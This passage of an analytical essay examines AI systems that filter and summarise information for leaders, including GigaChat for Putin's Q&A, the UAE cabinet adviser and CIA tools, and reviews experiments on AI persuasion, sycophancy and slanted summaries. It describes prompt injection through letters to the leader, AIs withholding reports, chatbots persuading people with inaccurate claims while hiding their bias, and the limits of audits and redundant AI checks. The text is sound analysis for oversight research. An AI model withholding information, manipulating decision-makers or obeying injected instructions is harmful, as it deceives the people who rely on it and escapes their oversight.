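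### The AI that reads letters to Putin

Every December Putin answers questions from the public on television. In TASS's *Kremlin says AI will be used to aggregate data for Putin's Q&A*, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov announced that an AI would process the questions for the first time in 2024. The system, GigaChat, belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Volunteers had previously read the millions of questions, which Peskov said took them all year. He said Putin would now understand "all issues" before the broadcast, including what troubled each region and city.

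The number of questions has kept growing, and GigaChat has taken on more duties. In December 2025 a Sberbank executive said that GigaChat identified which authority each question was meant for, according to TASS's *Over 100,000 questions received ahead of Putin’s year-end Q&A session*. Two weeks later Peskov put the total at almost three million, according to Adnkronos' *Kremlin, ‘almost 3 million questions for Putin’* (2025). At a meeting with Putin in November 2026, Sberbank's head, German Gref, described two new versions, an operator and an assistant, the magazine Profile (2026) reported. The operator takes calls round the clock, asks follow-up questions and checks whether what callers say is reliable, according to the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026). Peskov said the same day that the AI now chooses which agency, and which unit within it, should receive each complaint, the news site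 Life.ru (2026) reported.

A Sberbank specialist said that GigaChat handles about 100 appeals a minute (Mamaev 2026, *GigaChat processes about 100 appeals a minute*, Vesti). Khlevniuk assumed that each person reading letters to Stalin needed ten minutes per letter. At that speed, Poskrebyshev's department, which was to have fifteen people, would have needed a thousand reading at once to match GigaChat.

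This is filtering and summarising on a scale Poskrebyshev could not have attempted, and the summaries can leave out a good deal even when everything in them is true. In December 2025, when GigaChat had counted 102,000 questions, TASS published the main topics. Social policy made up 15 per cent, the economy 9, the war in Ukraine 9, state and society 8, and infrastructure 7. These add up to 48 per cent, so the list omits what more than half of the writers wanted, and a reader may not notice because a list of five topics looks complete. Putin may have received a fuller version. If he did not, he was in the same position as Enke's subjects in Bonn, who averaged the numbers on the screen and did not account for the ones they hadn't been shown.

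People still do much of the selecting. Peskov spoke in 2025 of "selected questions" from citizens, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin holds annual call-in show in Moscow* (2024) describes the members of the public who took part the year before as carefully vetted. The AI operator works alongside a call centre of volunteers. In a second article, Mamaev reported that the Sberbank specialist called GigaChat's help "partial". According to headlines on the same site, GigaChat sends sensitive appeals for priority checking, and a human checks the most difficult ones. Whoever does that checking has more power over what Putin hears than the software does. If he answered a hundred questions out of three million, the AI's sorting would matter mainly for his general picture of the rest.

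Some complaints never reach the AI. In occupied Mariupol, police threatened residents who had sent in critical videos before the 2025 broadcast, according to a Telegram news channel cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Mariupol residents threatened for submitting critical questions for Putin’s annual Direct Line* (2025). Even an accurate sorting system would then show few complaints from Mariupol.

### Advice to the UAE cabinet and drafts at the CIA

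In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, and analyse their decisions in real time. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as currently advising these boards.

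An AI system that advises a whole cabinet together has none of a gatekeeper's four powers. The ministers still have their own staff and papers, and each hears what the system tells the others. It can change their minds only by persuading them in front of colleagues who can object.

The AI adviser's seat on the Ministerial Development Council may matter more than its seat in the cabinet. The council, which the government renamed the AI and Development Council in April 2026, reviews policies and draft laws from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. It also supervises the spread of AI through the federal government. A proposal that the council sends back for more work may never reach the cabinet. This power resembles that of Romer and Rosenthal's official,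 who decides which single proposal the voters see.

American intelligence officers use AI at a greater distance from the leader, but more directly in producing the text he reads. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement. Defense One's account of the speech does not mention this, so it may be Semafor's reading of the word "generate". Semafor also reports that Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

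Ellis said that these tools would flag trends for people to review, edit drafts, check them against the agency's professional standards and help to draft key judgments, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and a busy president may read nothing else. An analyst who starts from an AI's draft can change every word, but is less likely to add a conclusion that the draft left out. Flagging trends has a similar effect at an earlier stage, because analysts can review only what the system flags unless they search for themselves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology does not exist and that the CIA cannot wait for one.

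| AI system | What it does | Gatekeeper's power | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sorts appeals to Putin and reports what they are about | Filtering and summarising | Kremlin staff, and everyone else who reports to Putin |
| GigaChat's operator | Questions callers and checks their information | A small part of deciding who gets through | Volunteers who take calls |
| GigaChat's routing | Chooses the agency that receives each complaint | Closest to order transmission, though Putin has not yet decided anything | Officials who can pass a complaint on |
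| The UAE's National AI System | Advises the cabinet, a ministerial council and many boards | None directly (it can persuade) | Ministers and their staff |
| The CIA's tools | Flag trends and help to draft key judgments | Filtering and summarising, at a distance from the president | Analysts, their superiors and other agencies |

None of these systems is a leader's only source of information, and none drafts a leader's orders. Putin has generals, ministers and spy chiefs who report to him in person, so even a badly biased GigaChat could determine his view only on subjects that nobody else tells him about, such as heating in provincial towns. But governments have little reason to publicise how they prepare secret briefings, and the uses they announce are probably the least sensitive.

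### Human and AI gatekeepers compared

A human gatekeeper brings his own ambitions and grievances. Bormann wanted power for the party and himself, and Poskrebyshev worked for the man whose police had shot his wife. An AI has whatever aims its training left it with, and its makers cannot yet reliably identify them. It may have none beyond its task, in which case it cannot steer a ruler's decisions towards ends of its own, but it can still mislead him. If engineers train a system on ratings from palace staff who give high marks to cheerful summaries, its summaries will lean towards good news, as a frightened clerk's would, even though nobody planned it and nobody in particular benefits. The aims of the system's administrator are often the bigger worry. He could add one line to the instructions to have the system file every complaint about conscription as a duplicate, and he would not need the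 cooperation of fifteen human readers who might talk.

Sejanus won Tiberius's complete trust only after more than a decade, when he shielded him during a rockfall. An AI can win trust through accurate routine work. If GigaChat sends a million complaints about broken boilers to the correct office, officials will reasonably stop checking where it sends them. They may then also stop checking which complaints it treats as important, although sending complaints to the correct office is poor evidence that it judges their importance well.

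An AI gatekeeper should leave better records than a human one. Historians cannot say what Poskrebyshev's readers left out after the war because most of those letters are gone. A computer system can keep every letter, along with its summary and score, at almost no cost, and can show a leader any original in seconds. These records are useful only if someone preserves them and is allowed to examine them. Stalin could write "give to me" beside an entry and see whether the letter arrived. But if the only practical way to search three million letters is to ask the AI that sorted them, the same AI also determines what a leader sees when he asks for "anything about food shortages".

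An AI is also easier to dismiss than Sejanus, since it commands no guardsmen and has no clients in the Senate. Early in 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out the tools of Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic had refused to loosen its rules against using them for surveillance inside the country or for weapons that operate without human control, and it challenged the government's action legally. Defense One reported that Ellis, without naming Anthropic, said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI and was looking for several suppliers. A government can therefore decide quickly to drop an AI supplier, though "phase out" suggests that stopping takes longer. Stopping also gets harder with time, because an office that has dismissed the people who used to read the mail has to find new ones before it can stop using the AI.

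Bormann could sit in on Lammers's conversations with Hitler, but he could be in only one place at a time. The same AI can work in the president's office, six ministries and the intelligence service at once, as the UAE's system does on its many boards. This can remove the protection that rulers got from rivalry among their advisers. Hitler's lieutenants informed on one another, and Bülow could outdo Eulenburg because the two men had different allies and abilities. If rival ministers all prepare their papers with the same model, they may all leave out the same fact, and then none of them can use it against the others.

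AI intermediaries also give outsiders a new way to influence what a leader reads. To turn Poskrebyshev, a foreign power would have had to bribe or blackmail him, at great risk. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in a text they have been asked to summarise, so anyone who can write to a president whose mail an AI reads can try to give it orders, and can try again under another name. Developers have made such attacks harder, and a letter-sorting system that cannot send messages or delete files can do less damage. But an enemy who found wording that made the system rank certain letters last could use it thousands of times before anyone noticed.

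### A second AI as a parallel channel

A leader who worries about his AI might have a second one read the same letters and compare the results. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of the letters he ought to see. If their errors are independent, both miss the same letter 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time, or once in 400 important letters. If the second AI is a copy of the first and misses letters for the same reasons, both miss the same letter close to 5 per cent of the time, or once in 20. The second reading then makes the leader more confident but catches almost nothing that the first one missed.

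Real systems fall between these extremes, and together they miss more than one might expect. Suppose half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as treating letters in poor Russian as unimportant, and the other half are independent. Then both systems miss about 2.6 per cent of important letters, or one in 39, nearly all because of the shared blind spot.

Two AIs built on the same model share most of their training, so they probably share many blind spots. Giving the second one a new name and telling it to "look for what the first system overlooked" may help, since Enke's hint helped his subjects, but it cannot give the model judgement it lacks. A hidden instruction that fools one copy will probably fool the other. If the model has developed an aim of its own, both copies may have it.

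The second system may also copy the first one's choices instead of judging for itself if it can see which letters the first rejected. The leader's staff should therefore hide those choices until the second system has made its own. The Qing emperors took a similar precaution when they had officials send sealed reports straight to the throne.

A model from another company is a better second reader, and the CIA's wish for several suppliers could help, although Ellis wanted them for a different reason. The agency would have to run both models on the same raw reports and look at where they disagreed. Giving one supplier the Middle East and another East Asia would leave each of them unchecked. A different model also cannot supply information that is missing from the reports. Antonia's letter, if she sent one, was valuable because she knew something that no second reader of the soldiers' post could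 have found there.

### Checking what an AI withheld

An AI that screens a leader's mail can keep every letter it withholds, so his staff can check a random sample for letters he should have seen. Nobody could check Poskrebyshev's decisions this way after the war.

Suppose 5 per cent of the withheld letters should have reached the leader, and an inspector reads 60 of them. The chance that all 60 were rightly withheld is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was wrongly withheld. At ten minutes a letter, the inspection takes ten hours.

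If only 0.1 per cent of the withheld letters should have got through, a leader who reads 60 of them has about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of finding one. He would need to read about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance, which would take 500 hours. A staff of fifteen could do that in a week, so a determined leader could still have the check done. For a 95 per cent chance, the number of letters to read is roughly three divided by the share wrongly withheld.

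That rule is no use when a single letter matters. If one warning of a coup lies among three million withheld letters, the staff have to read 2.85 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Gatekeepers who want to change one big decision need to hide little more than that. Random checks are therefore good at catching routine bias, such as a system that regularly drops complaints from villages, but are unlikely to catch a rare, deliberate omission.

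One bad omission is not enough to establish even routine bias. With an error rate of 5 per cent, a check of 60 letters finds three errors on average, far too few to tell whether the mistakes favour anybody. A check of 600 would find about thirty, and if twenty-five of those were complaints about the same minister, the leader would have reason to ask why. The inspector should also compare some summaries with their originals, since a summary may omit a letter's main point, as happened with Levchenko's question about Stalin's successor.

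A second AI could in principle read every rejected letter. At GigaChat's speed, three million letters would take about three weeks. This would avoid the limits of checking only a sample, provided the second AI did not miss the same things as the first, so people would still need to check a sample of its work.

Someone independent of the gatekeeper has to choose the sample and judge it. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of finished reports from the past decade and found these 19 politically biased, and an internal review under Ellis reached the same conclusion. The board had the advantage of being outside the agency, but it serves the president, and a leader can also use such a review to get rid of analysis he dislikes. A review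 of finished reports can find a slanted paper that reached its readers, but not a warning that an analyst never wrote up or that a triage system never flagged.

An audit of an AI cannot recover information that people kept out of the system. According to many sources cited by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025), Putin's generals may be telling him what he expects to hear about the war in Ukraine. If they are, an AI could summarise their reports faithfully, a second AI could confirm the summary, and an inspector who read every original would find nothing wrong. To learn what the reports left out, Putin would have to talk to officers at the front whom the generals had not chosen, and those officers would have to believe that he would not punish them for answering honestly.

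## AI filtering compared with AI persuasion: the experiments, 2023–2026

An AI that handles a leader's papers could steer him by leaving things out or by trying to persuade him. The closest thing to a direct comparison is an online shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time.

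Among readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book. The figure was 26.8 per cent among those who asked an AI chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. Only 22 per cent of the readers it tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

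Persuasion therefore beat filtering by 34 points, but the filter in this experiment was weak because it only changed the order of the books and left all the rivals on the screen. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of them sponsored. If it had shown only the sponsored book and one rival, readers picking at random would have chosen the sponsored book half the time, without any persuasion. If it had shown no rivals, the sponsored book would have been the only choice. A filter that removes rivals fails only if people realise there should be more to choose from, and Salvi and colleagues did not test whether they would.

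The chatbot's persuasion also included a good deal of slanted summarising. It wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival, and it described the rivals flatly or added warnings about them. Both habits predicted readers' choices better than praise for the sponsored books did, though the chatbot praised those so consistently that the effect of praise was hard to measure. It rarely invented facts. Since the chatbot picked its own tactics in each conversation, these are only correlations, but they suggest that some of the 34 points came from how it summarised the alternatives. A chief of staff does much the same by giving one general's plan a page and another's a single line.

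### What AI summaries do to their readers

A summary can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, compared the tone of texts such as product reviews with that of their AI summaries. The tone changed in 26 per cent of cases, for example from negative to neutral. About 10 per cent of the summaries relied too heavily on the early part of the source.

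The researchers then tested whether this affects decisions. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them, but not both. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for those who read the originals.

This 32-point difference is much larger than an ordinary summary would produce, because the researchers picked examples in which the tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reported that only about 1 to 2 per cent of summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one. Changes from positive to neutral were far more common.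 Most of the models were also small, and the best known, GPT-3.5, was already old.

Larger audits give a more favourable picture of AI summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles and found that the articles supported about 83 per cent of the sentences in the summaries. The summaries were also less partisan, angry and fearful than the articles. A leader might well benefit from the change in tone, unless the fear was in a warning he needed to take seriously. Even a summary with support for every sentence can leave out the most important paragraph of the article.

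AI summaries may soften reports most when the news is bad. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews made hotels sound better, and that the effect was about twice as large for bad hotels as for good ones. The slides don't show whether anyone booked a worse hotel as a result. But a ruler whose reports went through such a system would find it harder to tell a failing province from a healthy one.

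Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics, some with an AI summary stressing benefits or harms and some without one. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Summaries stressing harms also changed people's intentions and policy support, by slightly less, while those stressing benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries stressing benefits had the most influence on people who knew little about the topic. If the same is true of leaders, an AI would influence them most on matters they normally leave to others.

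### When readers also see the originals

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, and again after reading an AI summary and four of the customer reviews it was based on, in either order. The researchers estimated that the summary moved opinion by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either position.

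When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews. Access to the originals therefore helps, but it helps most if people read them first, which a leader who uses summaries to save time will not do. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more.

The researchers made these summaries misleading by reversing judgments in Amazon's real ones, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow, rather than by leaving information out. They did filter the reviews, showing each participant either four favourable or four unfavourable ones for a product, all written by real customers. Overall, the selected reviews influenced people about as much as the summaries did, but they had more influence when the two conflicted. A leader who distrusts his AI's summaries and asks for the original letters can still be misled if the AI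 chooses which letters he sees.

### Omission with and without a purpose

The models in Alessa's study changed the tone of reviews without being asked to, and other experiments have found similar accidents. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared ways of searching for live events. People who had only a chatbot had to guess what was in the catalogue, so they found mainly what they already had in mind, although nobody was hiding the other events. They tended to pick from the top of the list, and they rated their choices lower than did people who also had ordinary search filters. Similarly, a president who asks an AI about food shortages could fail to learn about a fuel shortage because he didn't think to ask about it.

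An AI's leanings can also affect a text without anyone planning it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models rewriting people's posts shifted the opinions in them, even when instructed to keep the meaning. The shifts tended to be towards the views in the models' answers to direct questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.41).

A sycophantic AI may also leave things out. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the AI was more likely to mention a consideration if it favoured the option the user already leaned towards. The advice still brought users' choices closer together, apparently because even one-sided advice contained useful information. This effect was weaker when the AI agreed with or flattered users more. A leader with such an AI may therefore be better informed than he would be with no adviser, but less well informed than he believes.

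Researchers have tested deliberate omission by an AI much less on people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), AI systems chose which true information to reveal to influence a decision. But other AI systems played the decision-makers, and the 45 human participants served mainly to check that the set-up was plausible. In Salvi's experiment, the sponsored books served a goal, but all their rivals stayed on the list. The Bonn subjects who overlooked missing numbers were closer to the position of a ruler with a dishonest secretary, although a simple computer rule hid the numbers, not an AI with an aim.

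### How far AI can argue people round

The evidence on persuasion is much better than the evidence on filtering. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in Science, reporting three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Agreement was 10.5 points higher among those who talked to GPT-4.5 than among people who had no such conversation, and 11.8 points higher among those who talked to the most persuasive version of GPT-4o. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the change.

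Using facts made the models more persuasive. A model told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and the researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Later training made a bigger difference than the extra computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

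Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average AI in the study. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make things up increased its false claims without making it more convincing. More likely, accuracy fell because a model trying to make as many factual claims as possible runs out of accurate ones.

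In a companion study in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues used chatbots to try to change people's opinions of candidates. Short chats moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In the United States, likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved nearly four points on a 100-point scale (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*). Likely Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved only about 1.5 points. These effects may have been smaller than the British ones because Americans had already heard a lot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. A ruler's views about his generals may be just as hard to change. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both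 studies (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), adds that the chatbots' factual claims were not always accurate, especially when they argued for right-wing positions.

Newer models have beaten expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. After two four-hour sessions studying the AI, the debaters still moved opinion by only 9.7 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for talking to an AI.

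The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. An AI might therefore have trouble out-arguing a leader who gives it only two minutes. But lack of time should make filtering more effective, because a busy leader reads the summary and skips the documents behind it.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A leader's AI, however, could repeat its arguments every morning, which might keep the effect from fading.

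An AI that persuades with dozens of facts also selects them, because it leaves out the facts on the other side. The leader at least knows that somebody is making a case to him, but he may judge what he hears poorly. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

### Warnings

Telling people that a text comes from an AI seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written policy messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between those who saw an AI label and those who did not. Salvi and colleagues warned one group of readers that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored" on the screen, but 55.5 per cent still chose one. When instructed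 to hide what it was doing, the chatbot persuaded fewer people (40.7 per cent), but only 15 per cent of the readers in that group reported any bias.

A warning that the AI is biased towards the opposing party works better. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Some had first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a picture of the head of OpenAI with one of that party's leaders. The warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people who read it wrote more and argued back more. But the AI was arguing for the view that most economists hold, so the warning made people more resistant to a correction, and suspicion could likewise lead a ruler to reject good advice.

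Unlike these warnings, Enke's hint about the unseen numbers dealt with missing information. It worked well on some of his subjects, but they knew how many numbers there were. A leader warned that his AI may leave things out still needs the originals, or at least a list of them. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* suggests that this need not take him much time, since people who had both a chatbot and ordinary filters did about as well as people without a chatbot. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a study of headlines that an AI had reworded to sound less partisan, raises the possibility that a new headline may change readers' judgments because they have no article to check it against.

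### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Order of the books | Share choosing a sponsored book | 22.4–26.8%, against 20% by chance |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot told to persuade | Share choosing a sponsored book | 61.2% |
| UC San Diego | AI summary instead of the review, in extreme cases | Share of cases in which people said they would buy | 84%, against 52% |
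| Wang and colleagues | Summary before or after reviews | Opinion on a five-point scale | 0.9 or 0.4 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Search page with or without a summary | Attitude to a health topic | About 0.25 standard deviations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | Agreement from 0 to 100 | 10.5 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation with newer AI | Agreement from 0 to 100 | About 14 points |

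The 34-point gap between persuasion and placement in the book experiment is a share of readers, while the 14 points in the last row are a distance on a scale of agreement. A 14-point shift would change more or fewer decisions depending on where people start. A president who will approve a war once his support for it reaches 50 will still refuse if the AI moves him from 30 to 44, but will approve it if the AI moves him from 45 to 59.

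The stakes differ too. Salvi's readers had little reason to resist, since any of several books would have suited them. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, most took the dollar. A ruler deciding whether to dismiss his defence minister has stronger opinions and much more to lose.

None of these experiments tested serving officials or company executives. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closest, but its participants are people online playing city managers in a game. They make a forecast, may get advice from one or two AI systems or a human expert, and then revise the forecast. The game has no rivals who want to expose a bad adviser, as Goebbels and Speer did when they attacked the Committee of Three.

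Rivals could weaken both persuasion and filtering. A minister can answer an AI's argument only if he learns of it and has a better one, but he can expose a filter with one important report that the leader should have seen. Repeated decisions give him more chances to find such a report, but they also give an honest-looking AI more time to earn trust. A ten-minute experiment can't measure either effect.

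So far, AI persuasion has produced large effects in big, careful experiments, while experiments on filtering have mostly tested re-ordering, slanted wording or small selections of reviews. They have hardly tested filtering's strongest form, withholding true reports from someone who does not know they exist, so we cannot yet conclude that filtering is weaker than persuasion.

### An experiment that would settle it

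To compare filtering and persuasion fairly, researchers would have to give the same kind of decision-makers the same facts and an AI with the same goal, and vary only what the AI may do. The participants should be serving or recently retired officials. Each could decide twelve realistic cases, such as whether to evacuate a town below a damaged dam. Each case would come with twenty true documents, balanced so that officials who read them all would split about evenly. A coin toss would decide which option the AI had to promote, so that its goal would not depend on the merits of the case.

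The researchers would assign each official to one of four versions of the AI. A neutral AI would hand over all twenty documents with a plain index. A filtering AI would choose six and summarise them truthfully, without recommending anything or mentioning the other fourteen. An arguing AI would hand over all twenty and argue for its option, using only facts from the documents. The fourth version would both filter and argue. Every official would have half an hour for each case. Every AI would have the same word limit, because otherwise the arguing AI might have more influence just by writing more.

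Officials should first read a short neutral briefing and record which way they lean, much as players in the city manager game make a forecast before they get advice. If the disclosure models are right, the filtering AI should do best when the coin toss assigns it the option the official already prefers, and the arguing AI should have the advantage when it has to change the official's mind.

After the last case, the researchers would show each official everything and ask him to decide again. If he reversed several decisions that had served the AI's goal, those decisions would fit the definition of capture. But people tend to stand by their choices, as did most of the readers who had kept their sponsored books, even after learning of the promotion. So the researchers should also compare each group's first decisions with those of the officials who had the neutral AI.

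The researchers could then add the protections that leaders have. In half the cases, officials could ask for any original document by giving up a minute of reading time. In some cases, a human aide would hold three randomly chosen documents and be free to speak up. The researchers would record how often officials used these protections and whether they stopped trusting the AI.

To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, such as 60 against 70 per cent of decisions going the AI's way, each group in the experiment would have to make about 350 independent decisions. One official's twelve decisions are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If the correlation between them were 0.1, each group would need about 740 decisions, or 62 officials, and the four groups together would need about 250 officials for at least six hours each. Testing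 whether filtering and argument reinforce each other would take about twice as many officials, if the extra effect were also 10 points.
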